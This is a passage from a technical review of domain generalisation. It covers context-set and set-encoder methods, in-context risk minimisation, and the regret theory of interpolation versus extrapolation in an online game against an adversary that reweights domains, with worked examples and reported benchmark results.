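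The same inequalities hold between R_ext and R_full, with the margin computed from full knowledge of the domain. They imply that the condition in Lemma 1 is stronger than necessary for the 0/1 loss. If two hospitals have the same marginal, but the probability of pneumonia given a certain image is 0.8 at one and 0.9 at the other, the marginal doesn't determine the posterior, yet "pneumonia" is the best prediction at both.

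Another theorem gives a minimum gain without reference to the pooled predictor. Suppose we draw a random input, then independently draw two of the domains it could have come from. If their marginals lead to different predictions for that input with probability at least ε, and the margin is always at least γ, then using the marginal reduces the risk by at least γε/2. In the example, this guarantees 19 of the 32 points.

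Two experiments in the paper show how much the type of information matters. In one, a model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, with each reviewer as a domain, training on 1,252 reviewers and testing on 1,334 others. Adding 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person to the input raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent, a difference about as large as the baseline's margin of error. A person's writing seems to reveal only a little about how generously they award stars.

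In the other experiment, 1,481 annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and disagreed on about 40 per cent of the labels. Ordinary training reached 49.1 per cent accuracy. When the model also received a twelve-field profile of the annotator, including age, region, income and politics, accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent. Other people had written the sentences, so the text alone presumably reveals little about who is rating it. This resembles the two kinds of clinic, and the profile adds information about the annotator that the marginal lacks.

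### Checking whether a context set can help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, made the question testable on training data. Their models receive an input X and a context S, a set of n other unlabelled inputs from the same domain. They state three conditions in terms of mutual information. I(Y; S | X) is the average amount by which S reduces uncertainty about Y once X is known, and it is zero if S adds nothing.

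| Condition | Formal statement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The context improves label prediction | $I(Y;S\mid X)>0$ | Compare a label predictor that sees X and S with one that sees X |
| The context helps to identify the domain | $I(D;S\mid X)>0$ | Compare a domain predictor that sees X and S with one that sees X |
| Knowing the domain improves label prediction | $I(Y;D\mid X)>0$ | Give the label predictor the true domain |

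The condition in the top row is the goal, and the other two are necessary for it. The context S is related to the label Y only through the domain D, so S gives no further information about Y once D and X are known. Information cannot increase along such a chain, so I(Y; S | X) is at most the smaller of the other two quantities. If the context is large enough to identify the domain with certainty, S is at least as informative about Y as D is, and the condition in the bottom row is also sufficient.

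Context therefore cannot help under pure covariate shift, because knowing the domain adds nothing. It helps when both the inputs and the labelling rule change between domains, as with brands of MRI scanner whose images need slightly different classifiers.

If the context doesn't identify the domain with certainty, it can be useless even when both necessary conditions hold. In a slightly simplified counterexample from Müller and colleagues, domains 1 and 2 have inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, and domain 3 has inputs between 1 and 3. Below 1, the label is always 0 in domain 1 and always 1 in domain 2. Above 1, all domains agree on the labels. The conditions hold because a context set distinguishes domain 3 from the others, and knowing the domain would settle every label below 1. But the context doesn't help predict those labels, because an input below 1 already rules out domain 3 and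 no set of inputs can separate domains 1 and 2.

The tests can also mislead if the model is too simple. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* gives an example with two domains. In one, inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the threshold is at 1. In the other, inputs lie between 4 and 6 and the threshold is at 5. Each input identifies its own domain, so context adds no information, but a classifier restricted to a single threshold must fail in one domain. Giving it the domain fixes this. The paper reports a similar pattern in recognising objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A text description of the style added up to 1.6 points of accuracy with small image encoders and at most 0.8 with large ones.

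Müller and colleagues first tested their conditions on artificial data. Each of five domains was a cloud of points that sloped upwards, but the clouds were arranged along a descending line, so a single line fitted to all the data sloped downwards. One input was enough to identify its domain with 86 to 91 per cent accuracy, and a set of 32 was enough to identify it perfectly. Linear models with context did better than those without, both in the training domains and in whichever domain was left out. More flexible models sometimes failed when the omitted domain was at the end of the line.

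Context brought no benefit on two image benchmarks, for different reasons. In PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the domain could be identified from a single image 99.7 per cent of the time, so a context could add almost nothing. In OfficeHome, which has pictures of household and office objects, the domain could be identified more often from four images than from one (98.5 against 86.2 per cent), but even the true domain label did not improve object recognition.

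### Detecting an unfamiliar domain

The conditions concern the training domains, and a new domain may resemble none of them. Müller and colleagues therefore add a test for unfamiliar domains. The network summarises each context set as a vector, and the test measures the distance from a new set's vector to its nearest neighbours among the training sets. It flags the new set if this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances for held-out sets from familiar domains, so it wrongly flags about 5 per cent of familiar sets.

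The test task was to tell coloured digits below 5 from the rest, with label noise that limited any rule based on shape to 75 per cent accuracy. Background colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training domain and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the new domain. The combined system used an ordinary model on familiar sets and a shape-only model on sets that triggered the alarm.

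| Predictor | Accuracy in familiar domains (%) | Accuracy in the new domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Shape-only model | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, with an alarm that sees a set of images | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, with an alarm that sees one image | 84.0 | 14.0 |

No single coloured digit looks unusual, since every combination of shape and colour also occurs in training. Only the frequencies of the combinations change, and detecting that change takes a set of images (here 1,024). The accuracies imply that the one-image alarm went off for only about 6 per cent of the new images. The researchers obtained the shape-only model by training on data in which colour was unrelated to the label. This simplifies the problem, because in practice somebody would have to find such a model first.

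In a more realistic test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather after training on every season except winter. In those seasons, context reduced the squared error slightly, from 2.21 to 2.09. In winter, the error rose to 5.7 with context and 6.08 without. The alarm separated winter sets from the others perfectly (an AUC of 1), while the version that used single inputs scored 0.58, close to guessing.

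An alarm of this kind can only detect a new marginal distribution of inputs, so a clinic with a familiar mix of radiographs but reversed labels would never trigger it. An alarm is a reason for caution, but it does not measure error. Not every alarm means failure, since the models with context often predicted well in the left-out domains of the artificial data.

### Neural versions of the extended input

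The models of Müller and colleagues replace the fixed features of the kernel method with learned ones. A network φ turns each context input into a vector, the vectors are averaged, and a second network combines the average with x:

$$f(S,x) = g\!\left(x,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi(x_j)\right).$$

This is called a set encoder, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The average corresponds to the kernel mean embedding, and g supplies the nonlinearity that the kernel method gets from its second kernel. If φ outputs x and x², for example, g can compute the variance as the average of x² minus the square of the average of x. Training adjusts φ and g together, so they can learn to summarise whatever distinguishes the labelling rules. The summary has a fixed length, however, so it can omit some properties of the marginal.

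Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which Marvin Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to images. A convolutional network produces the vectors, and the classifier receives their average as extra image channels. Training minimises the loss of predictions made with this context, so the network learns to adapt to each domain in turn.

Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, took their domain features from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They wanted features that group images by style rather than by object. They clustered each candidate model's features and measured how well the clusters matched the true domains, on a scale from 0 to 1. On PACS, a diffusion model scored 0.85 and a standard image classifier scored 0.59. For matching object classes, the diffusion model scored 0.08 and the classifier scored 0.29.

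Their method, GUIDE, treats each cluster of training images as a pseudo-domain, so it needs no domain labels. It maps the cluster's centre into the feature space of an ordinary classifier and attaches the result to the features of every image in the cluster. Using the better of two diffusion models for each benchmark, GUIDE averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 63.7 per cent for pooled training. The largest gain was on wildlife camera-trap images, from 47.0 to 51.3 per cent. GUIDE's figures are somewhat optimistic, because Thomas and Ghadiyaram chose the number of clusters that gave the best test accuracy.

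Unlike marginal transfer learning, GUIDE assigns each test image to the nearest training cluster without using the other images from the new domain. The extra feature is therefore a function of x and adds no information to it. Its benefit must come from what the diffusion model learned in its own training and from making classification easier. Clustering does seem to make classification easier, since on PACS adding the cluster features improved accuracy by 3.3 points, while adding the raw diffusion features improved it by 1.3.

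### Context in a prompt

Large language models can pick up a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In the usual definition, as in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025), the prompt contains labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues proposed in *Context is Environment* (2023) that a domain's unlabelled inputs can also be treated as a prompt.

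Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), repeatedly picks a training domain and draws a sequence of examples from it. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts each label from the current input and the inputs before it. In a new domain the inputs arrive one at a time, and those already seen become the context for the next. The transformer summarises them by attention,

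$$a(x) = \frac{\sum_j w(x,x_j)\,Vx_j}{\sum_j w(x,x_j)},$$

where training determines the matrix V and the weighting function w. With equal weights this would be a plain average, as in a set encoder. Because the weights depend on x, each query gets its own summary, which can single out one relevant example that an average over the domain would dilute.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal ICRM predictor does as well as one that knows the domain, once the context is long enough. The theorem assumes that some function of x and the context converges to the features of the domain that determine the label of x. This assumption is close to the condition of Lemma 1, because it requires the unlabelled inputs to determine the posterior. No such function exists for the two kinds of clinic, because their contexts have the same distribution.

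According to another of their theorems, even one context input helps, and each additional one helps further, if the input and the domain depend on each other and both directly affect the label. This is too strong as stated, because the example with three overlapping domains meets these conditions and no amount of context helps there. The conclusion needs an additional assumption such as faithfulness, which requires that variables connected in a causal graph are statistically dependent.

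The result for new domains assumes that the inputs of each class are normally distributed. A learner can then identify the two groups of points from unlabelled data, but not which group has which label. Gupta and colleagues resolve this by comparing the new domain with the training domains. They prove that some in-context algorithm predicts optimally on new domains whose parameters are closer to those of some training domain than to those of any training domain with its labels swapped. They do not prove that training a transformer finds that algorithm.

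Their experiments compared ICRM with pooled training on four image data sets. The last column is for a version of ICRM trained on contexts that mixed all the domains.

| Data set and its domains | Pooled training (%) | ICRM, no context (%) | ICRM, 25 inputs (%) | Mixed-context version, 25 inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, writers | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| Rotated MNIST, angles | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 92.6 |
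| Camelyon17, hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, image corruptions | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The handwriting results fit the theory well. Seeing 25 unlabelled characters by the same person improves recognition by more than eight points, and most of the benefit disappears if training mixes writers. ARM, which uses a plain average, reached 83.9 per cent with the same 25 characters.

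On the tumour images of Camelyon17, ICRM does best with no context, so its large advantage over pooling cannot come from information about the new hospital. The transformer alone does not explain the advantage either, because the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. This result does not contradict their proof that ICRM without context equals the pooled predictor, because the proof covers only ideal predictors on the training domains.

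Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, make the connection to Blanchard and colleagues explicit by defining in-context learning as prediction from a pair (P̂, x) under the same two-stage sampling model. The similarity between two pairs is again the product of a term for the contexts and a term for the points. They prove that linear transformers, a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the context, can learn the map from context distributions to prediction rules at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. In this setting, in-context learning is mathematically identical to marginal transfer learning with a transformer in place of a kernel, so both Lemma 1 and its counterexample apply.

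Labelled prompts are a different problem. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also draws training and test tasks from one meta-distribution, but every task in it has the same input distribution. That distribution therefore gives no information about a new task, and all the information comes from the labels in the prompt. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the standard case as ordinary classification, with the prompt's examples as a training set from the target domain. A labelled prompt could immediately resolve the case of the two kinds of clinic, which no unlabelled prompt can do.

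The extension to language models in everyday use is still an analogy. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a poem about gravity, which a model answers differently after learning that the reader is a teenager or a physics graduate. Like the annotator profiles, this information describes the situation and is not a sample of inputs from a domain. Liu and Zhou assume that the items in a context are independent draws from one distribution, but the meaning of a text depends on word order. A user's prompt also may not come from the same meta-distribution as the training text.

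## What does the online game prove about interpolation and extrapolation?

Marginal transfer learning and its successors need unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't require these. In their game, an adversary reweights N given domains. Interpolation allows only non-negative weights, while extrapolation also allows negative weights down to −c. Their theorems address how well any learner can do in each case, how much computation this takes, and whether any method improves on pooled training.

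### One round against the adversary

In the one-round version, the learner picks a predictor f. The adversary sees it and picks weights λ₁, …, λ_N that are non-negative and sum to 1. The test distribution is the corresponding mixture of the domains. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the risk on the mixture is the same mixture of the separate risks:

$$R_\lambda(f) = \lambda_1 R_1(f) + \dots + \lambda_N R_N(f).$$

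A weighted average never exceeds its largest term. If a predictor has risk 0.10 at one hospital and 0.30 at another, any blend of the two patient populations gives a risk between those numbers, and the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the second hospital. Therefore

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} R_\lambda(f) = \min_f \max_{i} R_i(f).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of group DRO, which trains for the worst of the given domains. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) starts from an adversary who may choose any mixture of domains and uses this argument to reduce the problem to single domains. Training a predictor for the worst domain therefore protects it against every mixture, but allowing mixtures does not make it more robust.

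Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the weights go below zero. They must still sum to 1, but each may be as low as −c. To find the adversary's best choice, write each weight as −c plus a non-negative amount. These amounts sum to 1 + Nc, and the adversary gains most by giving the whole sum to the domain with the highest risk. The result is

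$$(1+Nc)\max_i R_i(f) - c\sum_{i} R_i(f) \;=\; \max_i R_i(f) + Nc\left(\max_i R_i(f)-\bar R(f)\right),$$

where R̄ is the mean of the N risks. Again only N choices matter. They are the vertices, or corners, of the set of allowed weights, and at each vertex one domain has weight 1 + (N − 1)c and all the others have weight −c.

The last term penalises unequal risks. With two domains and c = 1, a predictor with risks 0.10 and 0.30 scores 0.50, while one with a risk of 0.32 in both scores 0.32. Group DRO selects the first predictor and risk extrapolation selects the second. As c grows, the objective eventually requires equal risks in all domains, even if this means higher risk in the easy ones.

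Negative weights can represent domains that no mixture of the training domains can. In the coloured digits of Müller and colleagues, colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training domain and 80 per cent in the other, so the rate in any mixture lies between the two. Weights of −7 and 8 give −7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is the rate in the new domain. The colour rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.2 in the training domains, and the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both, so group DRO selects the colour rule. With c = 7, the adversary can raise the colour rule's risk to 0.9, while the shape rule's risk stays at 0.25 under any weights that sum to 1.

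Krueger and colleagues trained networks on this problem. Accuracy in the new domain was 22.3 per cent when they allowed only mixtures and 66.1 per cent when they allowed negative weights, although at least some of their results relied on settings tuned on the test domain. One weakness they point out is that the objective treats avoidable error and noise alike. If 30 per cent of the labels at one hospital are wrong, a large c favours a predictor that errs about that often at every hospital.

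In one round, interpolation and extrapolation both reduce to minimising the largest of N quantities. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this a shortcoming of the one-round game, because it does not reflect the common intuition that extrapolation is fundamentally harder. They therefore study a game with many rounds.

### The repeated game

A vector θ of parameters, from some convex set, now specifies the predictor, and R_i(θ) is its risk in domain i. Both players know the N risk functions from the start. Round t has three steps:

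1. The learner picks parameters θ_t.
2. The adversary sees θ_t and picks weights for the domains, which define the round's risk function f_t = λ_{t,1}R_1 + … + λ_{t,N}R_N.
3. The learner suffers the loss f_t(θ_t) and finds out the function f_t.

After T rounds, the learner's regret is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta).$$

Regret is the usual measure of performance in online learning, which Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, describes as regret minimisation under worst-case assumptions. If regret is sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

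The given domains only determine which moves the adversary may make, and the learner starts without having trained on them. The game would represent ordinary domain generalisation if the adversary first played each training domain once and then a new combination. There is no sampling error, because the learner sees the whole risk function of each round. Rosenfeld and colleagues use "statistical complexity" to mean how regret grows with the number of distributions encountered, rather than with the number of patients or images.

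The game also requires a strongly convex loss. A function of θ is strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, so it has a single minimum and no flat stretches. The loss for linear regression with a squared penalty on the parameters is strongly convex, but the losses for neural networks generally are not.

### Interpolation costs a logarithm

Suppose there are two domains and one parameter θ, with risks θ² and (θ − 1)², so the optima are 0 and 1. The adversary alternates between the domains, starting with the one whose optimum is 1. The learner begins at 0.5 and then plays the mean of the optima so far.

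| Round | Learner plays | Optimum in this round | Loss | Increase in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The total loss is 1.94. The best fixed choice in hindsight is 0.5, which loses 0.25 in every round and 1.00 altogether, so the regret is 0.94.

The last column follows a simple pattern. In round t the regret increases by exactly the round's loss divided by t, so if y_t is the optimum in round t,

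$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(\theta_t-y_t)^2}{t} \;\le\; 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T \;\le\; 1+\ln T.$$

The division by t reflects how little a single round can change the best fixed choice after many rounds. If the adversary keeps alternating, the regret is 1.78 after 100 rounds and 2.35 after 1,000. Mixing the two domains doesn't fundamentally change the adversary's options, because a mixture with weight λ on the domain whose optimum is 1 has risk (θ − λ)² + λ(1 − λ). This is the same parabola centred at λ, plus a constant that cancels in the regret.

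The running mean is an instance of follow-the-leader, the strategy of playing whichever parameters minimise the sum of all risk functions so far:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\{f_1(\theta)+\dots+f_t(\theta)\}.$$

This is pooled training on all the distributions encountered, with equal weight for each round. For losses with curvature at least σ, a bound in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) limits its regret to

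$$\text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\nabla f_t(\theta_t)\|^2}{2\sigma t},$$

where the gradient ∇f_t(θ_t) is the slope of the round's risk at the learner's choice. If the slopes are bounded, this is of order ln T. In the example it holds with equality.

One might expect a learner to do much better by exploiting its knowledge of the N domains, since the adversary can only recombine functions that the learner already knows. The first theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues rules out a better rate. Suppose the curvature of every domain's risk lies between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. Then the regret when both sides play optimally satisfies

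$$V_T \;>\; \frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\ln T, \qquad g = \min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda}\|\nabla f_\lambda(\theta)\|.$$

The number g is the forceable gradient. Whatever θ the learner picks, the adversary can find a mixture whose risk has a slope of size at least g there. In the example, the two slopes are 2θ and 2(θ − 1). The learner's best choice is θ = 0.5, where both slopes have size 1, so g = 1. Both curvatures equal 2, which gives a lower bound of (ln T)/32. This is far below the upper bound of 1 + ln T, but the two grow at the same rate.

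The forceable gradient measures how much the best parameters differ between domains, and the number of domains does not appear in the bound. If the two optima were 0.45 and 0.55, g would be 0.1 and the bound would be a hundred times smaller. If a single predictor were optimal in every domain, g would be zero, and a learner could play that predictor from the start and have no regret.

The proof shows that the adversary can add regret of order 1/t in every round t. Let θ* be the best fixed choice for the rounds so far. If the learner strays from θ*, the adversary plays the average of all past rounds, which is itself an allowed mixture and has its minimum at θ*. Because the loss is curved, the learner then incurs extra loss that grows with its distance from θ*. If the learner stays close to θ*, the adversary picks a mixture whose loss has a steep slope g there. The best choice in hindsight then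 moves downhill by a distance of order 1/t, which lowers its total loss relative to the learner's by order g²/t. Summing 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T over the rounds gives regret of order log T.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show as a corollary that, after t distributions, a single new domain adds regret of order 1/t, and that pooled training attains this rate. Risk in the new domain need not shrink, because the corollary only concerns regret. In the alternating example, the running mean settles near 0.5 and its loss stays at about 0.25 in every new round, although parameters suited to that round's domain would have no loss. Its regret still grows slowly because no fixed predictor does better.

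### Without curvature, pooled training fails

The logarithmic rate depends on strong convexity. *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*, by Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues, studies the general game that Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted. Abernethy and colleagues find that follow-the-leader is exactly optimal when the adversary must play parabolas of a given curvature, and note that its regret can be linear when the losses are straight lines.

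Suppose every label is −1 in one domain and 1 in another, the prediction θ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error |θ − y|. The two risks are then linear in θ: 1 + θ and 1 − θ. The learner starts at 0, and the adversary opens with a mixture of the two risks, weighted 3/4 and 1/4, which equals 1 + θ/2. Pooled training next picks the prediction with the lowest total risk so far, which is −1, so the adversary plays 1 − θ and the learner loses 2. The lowest total is now at 1, so the adversary plays 1 + θ and the learner loses 2 again. If the adversary keeps alternating, pooled training has lost 199 in total after 100 rounds, whereas the best fixed prediction loses 99.5.

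Other strategies do better on linear losses, but none achieves logarithmic regret. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin each round to choose the loss 1 + θ or 1 − θ. The learner's expected loss is then 1 per round, whatever it plays. The best fixed prediction in hindsight benefits from the surplus of heads or tails, which averages about 0.8√T over T rounds, so the expected regret is about 8 after 100 rounds and 80 after 10,000. Online gradient descent, which takes a small step downhill on each round's loss, keeps regret to order √T for any convex losses with bounded slopes, so √T is the best achievable rate for them.

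### Negative weights can force linear regret

Subtracting one strongly convex function from another can leave something that is not convex at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to prove that, when weights may go down to −c, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Their construction uses two domains with risks

$$R_1(\theta)=\theta^2, \qquad R_2(\theta)=\theta^4+\frac{\theta^2}{2c}.$$

Take c = 1 and let θ range from −2 to 2. Weights of 2 and −1 are allowed, and they produce

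$$h(\theta) = 2R_1(\theta)-R_2(\theta) = \tfrac32\theta^2-\theta^4.$$

This function is zero at θ = 0, positive for other values between −1 and 1, and falls steeply to −10 at θ = 2. If the learner plays a θ strictly between −1 and 1, the adversary plays h, and the learner's loss is at least 0. For any other θ, the adversary plays R_1 alone, and the loss is at least 1.

In a game of 100 rounds, a learner that plays outside the interval at least 50 times loses at least 50, while θ = 0 would have lost nothing. If the learner plays outside the interval fewer than 50 times, the adversary plays h at least 51 times and R_1 at most 49 times. The fixed choice θ = 2 would then have a total loss of at most 51 × (−10) + 49 × 4 = −314, while the learner's total is never negative. So the regret is at least 50 in either case, and at least half the number of rounds in general.

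Randomising does not help the learner, because the adversary sees θ_t before moving. A weaker, oblivious adversary has to choose the whole sequence of weights before the game starts.

### Sublinear regret is NP-hard

Even against an oblivious adversary, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that achieving sublinear regret under extrapolation is NP-hard. The proof turns the game into a problem about graphs. A stable set in a graph is a set of vertices no two of which are joined by an edge, and computing the size of the largest one is a well-known NP-hard problem. The connection comes from a formula by Motzkin and Straus, which *On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (2024) uses for hardness results of its own:

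$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = \min_{\theta}\;\theta^{\top}(I+A)\,\theta,$$

where γ is the size of the largest stable set, θ ranges over probability distributions on the vertices, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix A has a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The expression on the right is the probability that two vertices drawn independently from θ are either identical or joined by an edge. On a path of three vertices, the two endpoints form a stable set. Giving each of them probability 1/2 makes the expression 1/2, whereas spreading the probability evenly over all three vertices makes it 7/9.

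This function is generally not convex, so it can't be the risk of a domain in the game. But a negative weight can produce it from two strongly convex risks. For a graph with m vertices, let

$$R_1(\theta)=\frac{\theta^{\top}(mI+A)\,\theta}{1+c}, \qquad R_2(\theta)=\frac{m-1}{c}\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

R_1 includes a large multiple of the identity, which gives it enough curvature in every direction. With weights 1 + c and −c, the adversary removes the added curvature and is left with the Motzkin–Straus function, which it plays in every round.

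The best fixed choice loses 1/γ per round. Suppose a polynomial-time learner had sublinear regret, and its average regret fell below 1/m after a number of rounds polynomial in m. Since γ is at most m, the learner's average loss would then lie between 1/γ and 2/γ, which determines γ to within a factor of two. Approximating γ even much more crudely is NP-hard, so no such learner exists unless P = NP.

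The adversary in this proof makes the same play in every round, and the learner knows the function from the first round, so the only difficulty is minimising it. Under interpolation this difficulty does not arise, because every sum of past risks is strongly convex and standard methods minimise such functions efficiently. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the difference as an exponential gap in computation, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time learners, assuming P ≠ NP, and a claim about exponential time needs a stronger assumption. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so extrapolation from a particular set of hospitals may be easy.

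### The price of extrapolation in rounds

If computation is free, how much regret does an oblivious adversary force under extrapolation? The fourth theorem gives a lower bound of order √T. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive it from prediction with expert advice, a classical problem in which a learner divides its trust among several forecasters and cannot avoid regret of that order. In their reduction the forecasts change between rounds, and so does one of the risk functions that should stay fixed. Three fixed domains are enough to repair this. On the interval from −1 to 1, with c = 1, let

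$$R_1=\frac{1+\theta+\theta^2}{2}, \qquad R_2=\frac{1-\theta+\theta^2}{2}, \qquad R_3=\theta^2.$$

R_1, R_2 and R_3 are all strongly convex, but negative weights let the adversary cancel their curvature, since 2R_1 − R_3 = 1 + θ and 2R_2 − R_3 = 1 − θ. These two linear losses recreate the game with absolute error. If the adversary chooses between them by coin tosses made before the game starts, every learner has an expected regret of about 0.8√T.

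The same domains show that plain pooled training does not achieve this rate. Pooled training is deterministic, so an oblivious adversary can work out its moves in advance and prepare the sequence on which it lost 99.5 over 100 rounds. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove more generally that every deterministic learner can have linear regret when losses are not convex.

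The remedy is to add noise. Follow-the-perturbed-leader draws a random vector z_t with positive entries in each round and plays

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\{f_1(\theta)+\dots+f_{t-1}(\theta)-z_t^{\top}\theta\}.$$

This is pooled training with a random tilt. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, explain how it works when θ is a single number. A sum of non-convex functions can have two distant low points of almost equal depth, and one more round can change which is lower. Pooled training then jumps from one to the other, and an adversary that foresees the jumps can exploit them. A larger tilt can only move the minimum to the right. If no loss is steeper than G, an extra tilt of 2G outweighs the effect of any single round. When the typical tilt is much larger than 2G, shifting it by that amount hardly changes its distribution, so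 the average jump between rounds is small.

The noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. With exponentially distributed noise of mean 1/η and parameters in an interval of length L, the argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T] \;\le\; \frac{L}{\eta} + 2\eta\,G^2L\,T.$$

The first term comes from distorting the objective and the second from the remaining jumps. Setting η = 1/(G√(2T)) balances them and gives a total of about 2.8·GL√T. For the three domains above, this is about 570 after 10,000 rounds. Plain pooled training gives nearly 10,000, and 80 is unavoidable.

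With many parameters, Agarwal and colleagues could prove only a regret rate of T^{2/3}. Suggala and Netrapalli improved this to √T, with a factor that grows with the number of parameters, for any losses with bounded slopes on a bounded set. Their guarantee also holds against an adversary that reacts to the learner's past moves but does not see the current random draw. The adversary in the earlier construction could force linear regret because it saw θ_t.

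Both results assume an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns an exact or approximate global minimum of any sum of past losses plus a linear term. The NP-hardness theorem implies that no efficient subroutine can do this for every instance. Suggala and Netrapalli defend the assumption by arguing that gradient descent seems to find good approximate minima in practice, even for deep networks.

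### What "minimax-optimal" means for pooled training

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude in the published version that ERM, "possibly with added structured noise", is minimax-optimal for both tasks. When weights are negative, ERM behaves very differently with the noise than without it.

| Task and adversary | Best guaranteed regret | Plain pooled training | Method that attains the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
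| Interpolation | Order ln T | Order ln T | Plain pooled training |
| Extrapolation, sequence fixed in advance | Order √T | Order T | Noisy pooled training with an optimisation oracle |
| Extrapolation, adversary sees each choice | Order T | Order T | None can do better than order T |

The difference between ln T and √T also depends on assuming that the losses are curved. With straight-line losses, regret already grows as √T under interpolation, so on that measure extrapolation is no harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues leave to future work the case where losses are merely convex. They suggest that the gap might disappear there, which agrees with the example of absolute error.

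Minimax optimality describes how regret grows against the worst sequence that the rules allow. Two minimax-optimal learners can still differ by large constant factors, and another learner may do much better than either on the sequences that hospitals actually produce. The theorems show that improving the rate requires further assumptions about the domains or the adversary.

The result also doesn't make pooled training the right choice when the worst domain matters most. Suppose the domain with optimum 0 appears in nine rounds out of ten and the domain with optimum 1 in the tenth. Pooled training settles at 0.1, with risks of 0.01 and 0.81. Group DRO picks 0.5, the minimax solution of the one-round game, with a risk of 0.25 in both domains. In the repeated game, where "minimax" refers to regret rather than risk, pooled training has the advantage. If the adversary plays only the domain with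 optimum 0, a learner that stays at 0.5 accumulates regret of 25 in 100 rounds, while pooled training moves to 0 after the first round and suffers no further loss.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also infer from the √T result that regularisation, meaning any device that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, is essential for generalising to new distributions. They see this as a theoretical justification for the results of an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues on photographs of celebrities. With standard settings, group DRO reached only 41.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group of test images, the same as pooled training, but it reached 86.7 per cent with a strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The connection is loose, because the penalty helped networks that had fitted their training images perfectly, and the game contains no finite training sets to overfit. Agarwal and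 colleagues also argue that a squared penalty does not stabilise follow-the-leader on non-convex losses and leaves its regret linear. The method that attains the √T rate uses random noise instead.

### Combinations that are not distributions

Negative weights describe a real domain in the coloured digits example, but in other cases they may not describe any distribution. If a certain kind of image makes up 60 per cent of one domain and 20 per cent of another, weights of −1 and 2 give it a probability of −20 per cent. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues respond by treating the adversary's move as a reweighting of risks, which makes sense even if no matching distribution exists.

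This choice affects what the hardness results imply about real domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a small regression problem, with squared loss and three possible data points, to show that their two risks θ² and θ⁴ + θ²/(2c) can arise in practice. With c = 1, the adversary's combination gives these points probabilities of 2, −1/3 and −2/3. The negative probabilities allow the risk at θ = 2 to be −10, although a squared loss is never negative.

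The problem goes beyond this example, because the proofs of all three extrapolation theorems rely on combinations whose risk is non-convex or a straight line. Such a combination cannot be a probability distribution, because the rules of the game require the loss to be strongly convex in θ for each data point, and an average of such losses under any probability distribution is also strongly convex. If the adversary could use negative weights only when the result is a probability distribution, every round's risk would be strongly convex. Plain pooled training would then again have regret of order ln T (for bounded slopes), and it would be as tractable to compute as under interpolation.

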